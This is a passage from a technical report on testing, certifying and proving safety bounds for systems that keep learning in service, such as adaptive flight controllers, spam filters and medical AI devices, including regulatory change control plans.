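Later work replaced the tree search with neural networks that learn how to choose events. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that this method found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and used less computation. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the approach to a simulated ship with a collision-avoidance system. A search program steered two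 other ships towards it, but was penalized for abrupt changes of course, which real ships seldom make. After training on 100 traffic situations, a version with a memory of earlier observations caused a collision in 68 of them, while two versions without memory caused collisions in 58 and 54.

Memory could help because the search program receives only part of the ship's state, and earlier observations contain clues about the rest. But the version with memory and the 58-collision version had almost the same average score during training, so the ten-collision difference is modest evidence that memory helps. All three versions were also scored on the situations they had trained on.

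Each run of a realistic simulator or physical system can take a lot of resources, so some testers first search an imitation that takes fewer resources to run. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) presents a method that updates the imitation as results arrive from the real system, and reports that it finds failures more efficiently across different agents. For an online learner, the imitation would also have to reproduce how the system learns, or it would become less accurate each time the learner updated.

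### When the search finds nothing

When a search finds a failure, anyone can replay the history and see it happen, which proves that the simulated system can fail. A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters, and they say they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. In their timed comparison, the search found more near-collisions when they gave it more computing time, so some of the shorter searches must have missed failures.

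A tester also cannot put 46,050 search runs that found no failure into the formula and claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The formula requires histories drawn at random from normal use, and a search does not select them that way. Most of the runs may have been small variations of one unpromising history.

Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, lets a tester focus on dangerous histories and still estimate the failure rate. She makes those histories more likely than they would be in service, then weights each result to correct for this. A failure on a history made 1,000 times more likely counts as one thousandth of a failure. To calculate the weights, she has to know how likely each history is in normal use, and every history on which the system could fail must have some chance of being selected. If users respond to what the learner does, those probabilities come from the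 same simulation of users and may have the same errors.

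## Designing the learner so that fewer histories matter

Sampling and searching take the learner's update rule as given. A designer can instead choose a rule for which a few histories represent all the others. The third premise of the argument is then false for that learner, and a team may be able to finish an exhaustive test.

### Learners that ignore order

Suppose a mail filter learns only by counting how many messages of each of ten kinds it has received. Two such filters that receive the same 20 messages in different orders end up with the same counts, so they treat the next message alike. A learner with this property is called order-invariant.

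To work out how many states the filter can reach, imagine sorting the 20 messages by kind and placing nine dividers between the ten kinds. Messages and dividers together fill 29 places, and the positions of the dividers determine all ten counts. The number of ways to choose those positions is

29! / (20! × 9!) = 10,015,005

A tester who runs a million histories a second can cover each of these collections once in about ten seconds, whereas running all 10²⁰ sequences would take 3.2 million years. The filter also has to give answers before the 20th message, but adding one history for each smaller collection raises the total to only 30,045,015.

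A designer can establish order invariance from the update rule, without running any histories. It is enough to show that swapping two neighbouring inputs a and b never matters, whatever the state s:

U(U(s, a), b) = U(U(s, b), a)

Repeated swaps of neighbours can turn any order into any other, so this condition covers histories of every length.

Counts and sums don't depend on the order of the observations, and neither do some Bayesian learners. These start with a probability for each hypothesis, multiply it by the probability of each new observation under that hypothesis, and rescale the results to add up to one. The product is the same in any order if each hypothesis treats the observations as independent, with probabilities that don't change over time. Order does matter to a learner that considers the hypothesis "spam is becoming more common", because the probability of spam then depends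 on when a message arrives. Rounding can also make the result depend on order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. Whole-number counts avoid this problem unless they grow too large for their storage.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, is generally not order-invariant. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the current error, so each step depends on where the weights already are. Take a learner with one weight w that tries to match a series of targets y:

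w′ = w + 0.5 × (y − w)

Suppose a learner's weight w starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each target. If the targets are 1 and then 0, w goes to 0.5 and then 0.25. If they are 0 and then 1, it ends at 0.5. If w instead moves 1/n of the way toward the nth target, it equals the average of the targets so far, and both orders give 0.5.

A designer who needs a neural network can still get order invariance by storing every input and retraining after each new one. Each time, the system sorts the stored inputs into a fixed order and trains from the same starting weights and random seed. If training is exactly repeatable, the learned state depends only on which inputs are stored, including any repeats, but every update requires a full training run.

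Even with order invariance, testing becomes impractical as histories get longer. With ten kinds of input, there are about 4.3 × 10¹² collections of 100 inputs, which would take 49 days to test, and 2.9 × 10²¹ collections of 1,000 inputs, which would take 91 million years. Order invariance saves little when the inputs are varied and the histories are short. For the controller with two 16-bit sensors, it only halves the 580,000 years needed to test all two-step histories, because two inputs can come in only two orders.

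An order-invariant learner gives an old input as much influence as a new one. After 10,000 messages, the next one moves a simple average by about a ten-thousandth of the difference between the new value and the average. If spammers then change their methods, a spam filter that learns this way needs another 10,000 messages before the new behaviour counts as much as the old.

### Learners that forget

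The rule with the fixed step of 0.5 adapts much faster. It depends on order, but it still helps a tester because when two copies with different weights receive the same target, each moves halfway towards it, which halves the gap between their weights.

More generally, suppose that any input x reduces the distance between any two learned states s and t to at most a fraction r of what it was, where r is less than 1:

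|U(s, x) − U(t, x)| ≤ r × |s − t|

Two states that start at most D apart are then at most rⁿ × D apart after n shared inputs. That distance falls within a tolerance e once n reaches

ln(D/e) / ln(1/r)

A weight that averages targets between 0 and 1 stays in that range, so D is 1. With a tolerance of 0.01 and r = 0.5, the formula gives 6.6, so the last seven inputs determine the weight to within 0.01, whatever the learner received before them. With ten kinds of input, a tester can run all 10⁷ windows of seven inputs in ten seconds. The tester also needs to run the 1.1 million possible histories of fewer than seven inputs.

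The table shows how quickly this advantage disappears when the learner forgets more slowly. The last column measures how well the one-weight averaging rule smooths out random noise. It gives the number of readings whose simple average would be equally precise, which is (1 + r)/(1 − r) if the readings' errors are independent.

| r | Inputs that matter | Windows to test | Time at a million a second | Equivalent number of readings |
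|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 10⁷ | 10 seconds | 3 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 10¹³ | 116 days | 5.7 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 10²¹ | 32 million years | 9 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10³⁰ years | 19 |

So the learner that takes ten seconds to test estimates a noisy quantity no better than someone who averages three readings. Flight engineers face a similar conflict between learning speed and steadiness. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reports that controllers set to learn quickly often develop rapid oscillations, especially when their sensors are noisy. Engineers usually need a detailed simulation to find a workable compromise.

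Forgetting also erases rare lessons. Suppose a filter with r = 0.9 learns to recognise a scam that arrives once a month. After 50 other messages, perhaps a single day's mail, that lesson retains about 0.5% of its original influence. A flight controller has a different problem in steady flight, when it has nothing new to learn. Jacklin explains that once a controller has nearly eliminated its errors, some learning methods start fitting measurement noise. If the controller kept forgetting, it could replace good settings with worse ones. Engineers can stop the learning while errors are low, or add a small disturbance to the controls to keep the data informative, though the disturbance makes the flight less steady. Jacklin notes that improvised fixes like these are themselves hard to verify.

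A fast-forgetting learner is also easier to manipulate, because its latest input counts for more. At r = 0.5, a single false target accounts for half the weight.

The tester must also allow for the tolerance. Suppose the system answers "yes" when the weight is above 0.6. A window that leaves the weight at 0.605 in the test could leave it at 0.597 in service, so she cannot treat the "yes" as established. Reducing the tolerance to 0.001 settles more of these cases, but at r = 0.5 it lengthens the window to ten inputs and the test to nearly three hours.

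Many learners do not forget in this sense. In Li and Hiratani's linear network, for example, a difference between two copies can last indefinitely in any direction that later tasks do not use. Designers can correct this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each update. In a linear model that takes small enough steps, a decay of 10% guarantees that r is at most 0.9. But if two copies of a perceptron with almost identical weights disagree about an example, only the copy that is wrong updates, and its weights jump away from the other's. Small differences can also grow when a deep network trains, so a designer cannot assume that r is below 1.

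A sliding window can give a better compromise. Suppose a learner stores its last 20 inputs, discards the oldest when a new one arrives, and bases its answers only on how many of each kind it holds. It must track the order of the inputs to discard the oldest, but the order does not affect its current answer. After the 20th input, that answer always depends on one of the same 10,015,005 collections, however long the system has been in service. The learner takes about ten seconds to test and averages over 20 readings instead of three, but it still forgets the monthly scam within a day.

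### Choosing among settings verified in advance

A designer can also finish all the learning before the system enters service and let the system switch between the results. Jacklin describes gain scheduling, the most common form of adaptive flight control in use when he wrote. A gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error. Engineers design a conventional controller, then work out a set of gains for each of a limited number of flight conditions and aircraft configurations. In flight, the computer selects a set based on measurements such as airspeed and altitude. At any constant condition the controller is non-adaptive, so engineers can verify each set by simulation and flight testing.

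The system learns nothing in flight, as with the settings table that Wilkinson and colleagues described. If the system has 200 sets of gains, a team has 200 controllers to verify, however long the aircraft flies.

The aircraft does not stay in one condition, however, and switching between gain settings can cause a failure that no single setting would cause. Suppose two numbers, (a, b), describe how far an aircraft has departed from its intended motion. At each step, setting P changes them to (2b, 0) and setting Q changes them to (0, 2a). Either setting alone removes any deviation within two steps. But if the computer alternates between them, starting with P, a deviation of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keeps doubling. The example is artificial, but it shows why a team has to examine the switches as well as the settings. With 200 settings, there are 39,800 possible direct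 switches, and limiting how often the computer may switch can make them easier to analyse.

A learner could also select the setting, for example by learning which of the 200 suits a particular aircraft best. Its history would then affect only which verified setting it uses, and a team could test every setting in all 200 conditions with 40,000 checks. Some combinations would fail, such as landing gains at cruising speed, and the designer could forbid those.

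According to Jacklin, gain scheduling with a fine enough grid can handle almost any set of flight conditions that engineers define in advance, but wing damage and partial control-surface failures can take infinitely many forms. Those are the cases for which researchers most want controllers that learn in flight.

### Releasing updates as frozen models

When a system doesn't need to adapt immediately, a team can collect data from its use, train a new version separately, freeze it, test it and then release it. Because the weights stay fixed during use, no sequence of inputs can produce untested weights. A team that issues four releases a year has four learned states to test instead of a new one after every input.

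Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built software to manage such releases and tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They retrained the model repeatedly on a growing dataset and tested 11 versions on the same 4,067 patients, whose records they had kept out of training. The first version detected 72.3% of sepsis cases. A later one, trained partly on data from another hospital, detected 70.2%. This was above the required minimum but below the first version by more than the permitted 1.5 percentage points, so the software referred it for clinical review. When the researchers added 25,000 deliberately corrupted records, detection fell to 42.8% and the software rejected the new version, whereas an online learner would already have been using its weights.

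Afdideh and colleagues designed the later data to trigger particular decisions, and they describe the thresholds as illustrative. The trial therefore shows that the release rules worked as intended, but it provides little evidence of how often real updates would fail.

Comparing each version with a fixed reference prevents a slow decline. If a team instead compared each release with the one before and allowed a drop of 1.5 points, ten releases could lose 15 points without failing any comparison.

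Repeating the tests for every release can take a lot of work. Suppose each release must process 46,050 inputs without a failure to support the claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 fail. If a doctor needs one minute to judge each output, testing one release takes about 770 hours. Weekly releases would take 40,000 hours a year, the work of about 20 full-time doctors. If each of 100 hospitals gets its own version, four releases a year means 400 models to test.

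Releases also slow adaptation. If testing takes 30 days and each version stays in use for 90, the newest data the model has learned from is between 30 and 120 days old. This delay may be acceptable when a hospital's patient population changes gradually, but a pilot whose aileron has just failed cannot wait for the next release.

### How a test set wears out

A team can save much of the doctors' time by collecting correct answers once and reusing them for every release. But the developers learn something about the test set from each result, and their later choices can start to fit its particular cases.

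Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 cases. Chance moves each score by about one percentage point. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 91.8% on average. If the team releases that version and reports its score, it will claim an improvement that does not exist, because the version's accuracy on new cases will still be about 90%. Versions of one model tend to make similar errors, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. It can be larger if developers study the cases that one version got wrong and adjust the next to fit them.

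Restricting what the developers learn slows this wear. Suppose an outside body keeps the test set secret and reports only whether each version passed. After 20 releases there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of answers, so the developers' reactions could have led them to submit at most about a million different models. The test set must be large enough that probably none of the bad ones among them would pass. For a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 and 99% confidence, the required number of cases is

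(ln 2²⁰ + ln 100) / 0.0001 ≈ 185,000

This is four times the 46,050 cases needed for one release, whereas 20 separate test sets of that size would contain 921,000. The calculation assumes that a version must pass every case and that no information leaks in any other way. The cases must also resemble normal use, which becomes less likely as the set ages.

### Change control plans for medical devices

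Regulators have begun to write rules for products that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A significant change normally requires a new submission. Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to avoid a new submission by having the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

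FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan should contain. The manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks, including those of all the changes together. It should compare every new version with both the original device and the previous version. If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the failure and leave the change out. FDA also asks how the manufacturer will keep test data away from developers and prevent bias if it reuses the data. The current edition (2025) keeps the same three parts. These recommendations are not binding.

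The 2024 edition includes devices that update themselves automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". FDA said it would consider plans for them, but noted their additional complexity and suggested that manufacturers set limits on the automatic changes. It also recommended that plans contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, which is hard to reconcile with open-ended learning. If a model changed after every patient, comparing each new version with the original and the previous one would require a full evaluation each time.

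Manufacturers have rarely used the plans, and mainly for frozen releases. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that researchers found plans for only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4%. According to Healthcare Dive, FDA official Jessica Paulsen told an advisory committee in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device. In 2026, Afdideh and colleagues still described marketed devices as generally locked.

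Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, shows how a plan can work. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that Fibresolve's manufacturer made without a new submission. The updated model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data were not used to train it. The manufacturer also had to confirm that the update was not inferior to the previous version for subgroups of patients.

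### European rules and aviation

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, whenever someone substantially modifies it. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial if the provider defined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this definition must be. A provider could, for example, give a range of permitted accuracy without describing which learned states might produce it. Article 15 separately requires providers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its future inputs.

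Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) that an update may trigger a new assessment under those rules, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell static models. One co-author works for Philips, a medical device manufacturer. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to the regulation, and legislators were still negotiating the reform in August 2026. Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but argue that it covers only changes a manufacturer can predict, so it does not accommodate models that keep learning from new data. Another EU regulation, adopted in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices until August 2028.

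Freyer and colleagues say the AI Act allows change control plans, while Afdideh and colleagues say no EU law yet provides an equivalent to the American procedure. Both descriptions may be fair, since the Act contains the exception but little detail on how to use it.

Aviation regulators have been more restrictive. The first guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published in 2021, covered only models that had finished learning and were frozen at approval. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports that EASA's guidelines apply to systems that assist or collaborate with people but exclude more autonomous ones, such as the controller built for that paper. In the United States, Jacklin wrote in 2008 that the Federal Aviation Administration had never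 certified an adaptive flight control system for civil airspace, and Konatala and colleagues repeated this in 2024.

Researchers can still fly such systems experimentally. Konatala and colleagues flew a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet, with a controller that learned during flight, and describe this as the first demonstration of its kind on an aircraft in that certification category. They checked 11 of their 15 requirements, including stable learning during longer manoeuvres and consistent behaviour in similar conditions. The other four included coping with turbulence and wind, and adapting to an engine failure. They assessed adaptation indirectly by lowering the flaps or landing gear to change the aircraft's aerodynamics.

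## Proving bounds that hold for every input sequence

A test flight in an aircraft that learns, like the one Konatala and colleagues made, provides evidence about that flight. A proof can also cover histories that nobody has run. It usually relies on some property P of the learned state that learning cannot destroy. The engineer has to show two things:

- the initial state s₀ has P;
- if a state s has P, then U(s, x) also has P, for every possible input x.

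The learner then has P after one input, therefore also after two, and so on for histories of any length.

For example, suppose the designer of the earlier learner, whose single weight became dangerous at 1.0, caps that weight at 0.9. Let P be "the weight is at most 0.9". P holds at the start, when the weight is 0, and no update can take the weight past the cap. P therefore holds after every history, including the slow drifts that the covering arrays missed. The number of histories doesn't matter, because the proof checks one general step instead of complete sequences.

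The value of a proof that covers every input sequence depends on what it bounds and what it assumes. Some proofs bound the number of errors a learner can make over its lifetime, and others bound the set of states it can reach.

### A limit on the perceptron's mistakes

The full perceptron adds an example to its weights when it wrongly answers "no" and subtracts the example when it wrongly answers "yes". Let x be the example, let y be 1 if its label is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", and let w·x be the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. After a mistake, the weights w become w + yx.

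Albert Novikoff's proof, published in 1962, makes two assumptions about the data. First, no example is longer than R, where the length of (2, 1), for instance, is √(2² + 1²). Second, some fixed set of weights u, scaled to length 1, gets every example right by a margin of at least g, so that y(u·x) ≥ g. The weights u must exist, but they don't need to be known. Suppose the perceptron starts with weights of zero and has made M mistakes.

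1. Each mistake adds y(u·x) to u·w, which is at least g. So after M mistakes, u·w ≥ Mg.
2. Each mistake changes the squared length of w from |w|² to |w|² + 2y(w·x) + |x|². The middle term is zero or negative, because the perceptron got this example wrong, and the last is at most R². So after M mistakes, |w|² ≤ MR².
3. Since u has length 1, u·w cannot exceed |w|. Combining the first two steps gives Mg ≤ R√M, and therefore

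M ≤ (R/g)²

If R = 1 and g = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, whether it receives a thousand examples or a billion, in any order and with any repeats.

The same calculation applies to copies A and B. The examples are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −1), all labelled "yes". Weights of (1, 0) get all three right by a margin of at least 1, and the longest example has a squared length of 5, so no sequence of these examples can cause more than five mistakes. Copy A made one mistake, and copy B made two before it reached the same weights as copy A.

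The bound does not limit when the mistakes happen or which inputs cause them. The hundredth mistake could come after ten years of correct answers. Two copies can both satisfy the bound and still give opposite answers to the same query, as A and B did.

The assumption about u is harder to defend than the one about R. Suppose the input (1, 0) arrives repeatedly, labelled "yes" and "no" in turn. The perceptron starts at (0, 0), answers "no", and moves to (1, 0). It then answers "yes", which is now wrong, and moves back to (0, 0). This cycle repeats, so every answer is wrong. Real labels often contradict each other, and a tester can measure the margin only on data she already has. If the margin in service turned out to be 0.01 instead of 0.1, the limit would rise from 100 mistakes to 10,000.

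### Doing almost as well as the best expert

Other bounds hold whether or not any set of weights fits the data. Suppose a learner combines the predictions of N "experts", which may be people, formulas or frozen models. In each round, every expert predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the learner predicts the weighted average of these numbers. When the true value arrives, each prediction's loss is its distance from that value. The learner then multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where a larger η makes the weights of inaccurate experts shrink faster.

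The proof follows the total of all the weights, which starts at N. Let L be the learner's total loss after T rounds and L* that of the best expert. The final total is at least the best expert's own weight, e^(−ηL*). A standard inequality shows that it is also at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Comparing the two gives

L − L* ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8

The best choice of η makes the right-hand side √(T ln N / 2). For 10,000 rounds and 10 experts, this is about 107, or 0.01 per round. With 1,000 experts, it rises only to about 186. The bound holds for every sequence of true values, even one that an opponent chooses while watching the learner.

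The difference L − L*, called regret, measures the learner's loss relative to that of the best expert, so a bound on regret does not rule out a large loss when all the experts do badly. If the best of the ten has a total loss of 4,000, the learner's loss may be as high as 4,107.

A designer could include a frozen, thoroughly tested model among the experts. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's total loss could then exceed that model's by at most 107. But this bound compares the two only on the inputs the learner actually received. It does not cover the different inputs that the frozen model's own outputs might have led to.

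### Keeping the miss rate near a target

A learner can also report how uncertain it is by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. A weather service might forecast a temperature between 14 and 19 degrees and aim for its ranges to miss the true value 10% of the time. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for choosing such sets. Its usual guarantee assumes that the data would be equally likely in any order, which is often false for a system in use.

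In 2021, Gibbs and Candès removed this assumption with a method called adaptive conformal inference. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the setting in use at step t, where a higher setting gives smaller sets. After each answer, the method updates the setting:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ)

Here mₜ is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. Every miss makes the next set larger, and every success makes it slightly smaller.

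Below a setting of 0, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so the setting rises again. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the setting falls. It therefore never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates shows that the number of misses differs from αT by exactly (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/γ when t = T, so after T steps

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

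With the target and starting setting both at 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 10,000 steps, the miss rate must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%, whatever the data. After 1,000 steps, the bound only limits the miss rate to between 0% and about 28%.

This bound does not limit the size of the sets. A forecaster who gave every possible temperature on nine days out of ten, and none on the tenth, would have a miss rate of exactly 10%. The bound also allows misses to cluster. Each miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, so if the setting starts at 0.1, the method can miss 23 times in a row before its sets must contain every possible outcome.

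Later work has mostly tried to improve how the method adapts. Gibbs and Candès ran several step sizes side by side and weighted them much like the experts above. In 2023, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani added terms that respond to accumulated misses and to predictable trends. In 2024, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates showed that the step size can shrink over time while keeping a guarantee for arbitrary sequences, which lets the setting settle when conditions are stable.

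### Whether few errors means safe behaviour

A lifetime limit of 100 mistakes would be excellent for a mail filter. A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second could satisfy the same limit and still make all 100 mistakes in a row, giving wrong commands for ten seconds.

Giving dangerous errors a higher loss doesn't correct this. The expert bound requires every loss to lie between 0 and 1, so a designer could count a crash as 1 and an ordinary error as 0.001. But with regret of 107, the learner could still crash 107 more times than the best expert. Multiplying all the losses by a constant doesn't help, because the bound grows by the same factor.

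All three guarantees also depend on the learner finding out the right answer after each step. They suit systems that can tolerate individual errors and receive prompt feedback. Where a single error can be fatal, engineers need a bound that holds at each moment.

### Functions that must fall when the error is large

Control engineers often look for such bounds with a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892. They choose a function V of the system's state that is never negative and is large whenever the error is large. They then prove that V falls whenever the error exceeds some threshold. The error therefore cannot stay above the threshold indefinitely, because V would eventually become negative.

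The one-weight learner that moves halfway towards each target gives a simple example. Suppose the correct weight is c, and noise puts each target up to 0.1 away from it. Let V be the distance between the learner's weight w and c. Each update halves this distance and then adds at most 0.05, half the maximum noise, so the new value is at most 0.5V + 0.05. If V is above 0.1, it falls, and once it is 0.1 or less, it never rises above 0.1 again. If the learner starts at a distance of 1, it is within 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ of the correct weight after n updates, which is 0.107 after seven. This bound holds for every sequence of targets within the noise limit.

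Jacklin and colleagues describe the method as an energy analysis. If a system's total energy never increases, the system is stable. This lets an engineer find stable ranges without solving the equations of motion. They consider the method hard to apply to realistic aircraft, but their more serious caveat concerns learning controllers. The analysis can show that a learning controller's error will eventually stay within some limit, but engineers cannot use it to calculate the limit or how long the controller will take to reach it. The one-weight example avoids this problem only because the noise limit and the correct weight's behaviour are known.

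Engineers can also analyse the update rule directly to derive conditions for stable learning, but Jacklin and colleagues note that for several common rules these conditions depend on input statistics that are generally unknown in flight. To use the standard methods for linear controllers, engineers must first freeze the learning, which removes the behaviour they want to check.

A proof that holds for continuous-time equations can also fail for the digital system that implements them. Wilkinson and colleagues list continuous-time operation among the assumptions that engineers should state and validate, and recommend discrete-time models for digital systems. For example, if a weight moves continuously towards its target, its error shrinks at any learning rate. But a digital version that moves 2.5 times the remaining distance at each step overshoots, and its error grows by half each time.

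### Bounded verification of a flight controller

An engineer has to find a suitable V to use Lyapunov's method. Tiwari, of the research institute SRI International, partly automated this search in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*. He chose a template for V with a few unknown constants and had a program look for values that would complete the proof. He calls the approach bounded because the program considers only proofs that fit the template. If it finds none, the system may still be safe.

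The controller was a neural network design that also formed the basis of a system on a modified NASA F-15. After damage to the aircraft, the network tries to learn a correction that cancels the effect of the damage. For rotation about one axis, let e be the difference between the desired and actual rates, and let I be the total of this error over time. Let d be the network's correction minus the true effect of the damage. The error then changes according to

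de/dt = −Kₚe − KᵢI + d

dI/dt = e

where Kₚ and Kᵢ are fixed gains. Tiwari's template was V = e² + bI², with b unknown. Differentiating it gives

dV/dt = −2Kₚe² + 2ed + 2(b − Kᵢ)eI

If b equals Kᵢ, the last term disappears. Suppose d always stays between −1 and 1. Whenever e is outside that range, V falls at a rate of at least 2(Kₚ − 1). Kₚ is about 4.9 for roll, 3.5 for pitch and 2.8 for yaw, so this rate is positive for all three. The error must therefore keep returning to the range between −1 and 1.

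The paper gives b = 10, which cannot be right for its stated gains of Kᵢ = 12.25 for roll, 6.25 for pitch and 4 for yaw. With b = 10, the term in eI does not cancel, so a large accumulated error could make V rise. Setting b equal to Kᵢ for each axis fixes the proof.

Tiwari also proved a version that compares the error directly with d. In this version, the error keeps returning, at least in the limit, to a level where e² ≤ 0.05d². The algebra above gives a ratio of 1/Kₚ², which is 0.041 for roll, 0.08 for pitch and 0.125 for yaw, so the figure of 0.05 is justified only for roll.

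The result holds for any initial weights, any type of damage and any history of inputs, provided that d stays within its limit. But that condition assumes that the network has learned well enough, which is what a tester most wants to find out. The proof never uses the network's update rule. It also shows only that the error keeps coming back within the limit, not how large it may become in between. Engineers can at least check during flight whether some of a proof's assumptions still hold.

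In a further analysis that did include the update rule, Tiwari proved that the controller and its weights settle down together, assuming that the damage and the values of the network's basis functions stay constant. These functions turn the aircraft's motion and control inputs into the quantities that the network multiplies by its weights, so their values would normally change as the aircraft moves. Tiwari calls this a strong assumption and says that weakening it remained a challenge.

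Tiwari's work on a second type of learner shows why some guarantees have to exclude certain input histories. Recursive least squares estimates the numbers in a linear formula from examples. Suppose the true numbers are (1, 1) and the estimate starts at (0, 0). For the inputs (1, −1), (2, −2) and so on, the true output and the prediction are both always 0. There is no error to correct, so the estimate never changes, but it would be wrong on the input (1, 0). When Tiwari generated inputs of this kind, the error in the estimate stayed at 100% however many arrived. With random variation of 0.1% added, the error fell slowly and was still about 10% after 10,000 inputs.

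Tiwari found almost the same thing in his models of two other adaptive flight controllers. Multiplying the data by a large factor sped up their learning. A tester who looked only at prediction errors would have thought the learner was working perfectly.

The method was also difficult to scale. Tiwari reports that the automated tools of the time sometimes could not handle models with as few as five variables, and that the program he used was unreliable in practice. He succeeded partly because he could analyse the three axes separately. But a successful search produces an explicit V, so another engineer can check the proof without repeating the search. Such a check shows that b = 10 does not work.

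### Keeping the weights in a box

A designer can limit the values a learner's weights can take instead of predicting what the learner will do. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend keeping each learned parameter within a known range that engineers can verify, and choosing ranges that guarantee stability. The engineer first proves that the system behaves acceptably for every combination of weights within these ranges. After each update, the system then clips the weights, moving any that have left their range back to the nearest limit.

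Copy A of the perceptron has weights (2, 1). Suppose it must always answer "yes" to (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −1), and that its first weight can range from 2 to 4 and its second from 0 to 1. The lowest possible sum for an input uses each weight's lower limit where the input value is positive and its upper limit where the value is negative. The highest sum uses the opposite limits.

| Input | Lowest sum in the box | Highest sum in the box | Answer for every setting |
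|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | 9 | "yes" |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 6 | "yes" |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 4 | "yes" |
| (−1, 2) | −4 | 0 | "no" |

These few sums cover infinitely many settings of the weights, and therefore every history. Now suppose the perceptron receives (−1, 2), labelled "yes". Its sum is 0, so it wrongly answers "no", and the update moves its weights to (1, 3). Without a box, this update would reverse its answer to (1, −1), as happened earlier. Clipping returns the weights to (2, 1), so all three required answers stay the same.

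The perceptron has also learned nothing, because no weights in this box output "yes" for (−1, 2). It will make the same mistake every time that example appears, and the mistake bound no longer applies. Weights of (3, 2) would classify all four examples correctly, but they lie outside the box. A box that let each weight vary by up to 0.2 from (3, 2) would keep all four answers correct, but the designer would have to know about the fourth example when choosing it.

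For some requirements, clipping the output is simpler than keeping the weights inside a box. If a rudder must never move more than ten degrees, a designer can cap the command and ignore the weights. A box is useful for requirements that depend on the input, such as giving the right answer to (1, −1).

### Finding a box for a neural network

The sums are exact for the perceptron because each weight affects the output directly. In a network with several layers, engineers can pass a range through each layer in turn, a technique called interval bound propagation. The resulting range includes every possible output, but it may also include impossible ones. Suppose a value h lies between 1 and 2, and a later layer calculates h − h. The true answer is 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of h as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. The excess width tends to grow with each layer.

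Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, use this technique to choose the box automatically. They train a network on one task and specify the minimum accuracy it must keep. A program then enlarges a box around the trained weights, using interval bounds to check that every setting inside meets this minimum. When the network learns another task, the method clips every update to keep the weights inside the box. To protect several earlier tasks, it keeps the weights in the region where those tasks' boxes overlap.

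The guarantee holds for any new data and any training method, as long as the system clips each update correctly. Even an attacker who chose every new example could not push the weights out of the box. The calculation finds the worst setting in the box separately for each test image, so it also identifies images that the system will classify correctly whatever new data it learns from.

The largest models in these experiments learned very little in this way. The table shows which parts could change.

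| Model | What the box covered |
|---|---|
| Digit classifier with two convolutional layers of eight channels and one dense layer | The whole network |
| ResNet18, a standard image classifier | Only the final classifier |
| Language models that turn text into lists of numbers | Only a linear layer added on top |

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues explain that the interval bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider. Small changes in the early layers disproportionately affect the bounds, so those layers may be barely able to change. The researchers say the method can in principle handle a model of any size, but a guarantee for a large model is of limited use if most of the model can't learn.

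Calculating the bounds takes at most four times as long as running the network normally. On two successive digit tasks, the whole procedure took an average of 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box, compared with 16 for ordinary training. An earlier method based on the same idea took 70 seconds.

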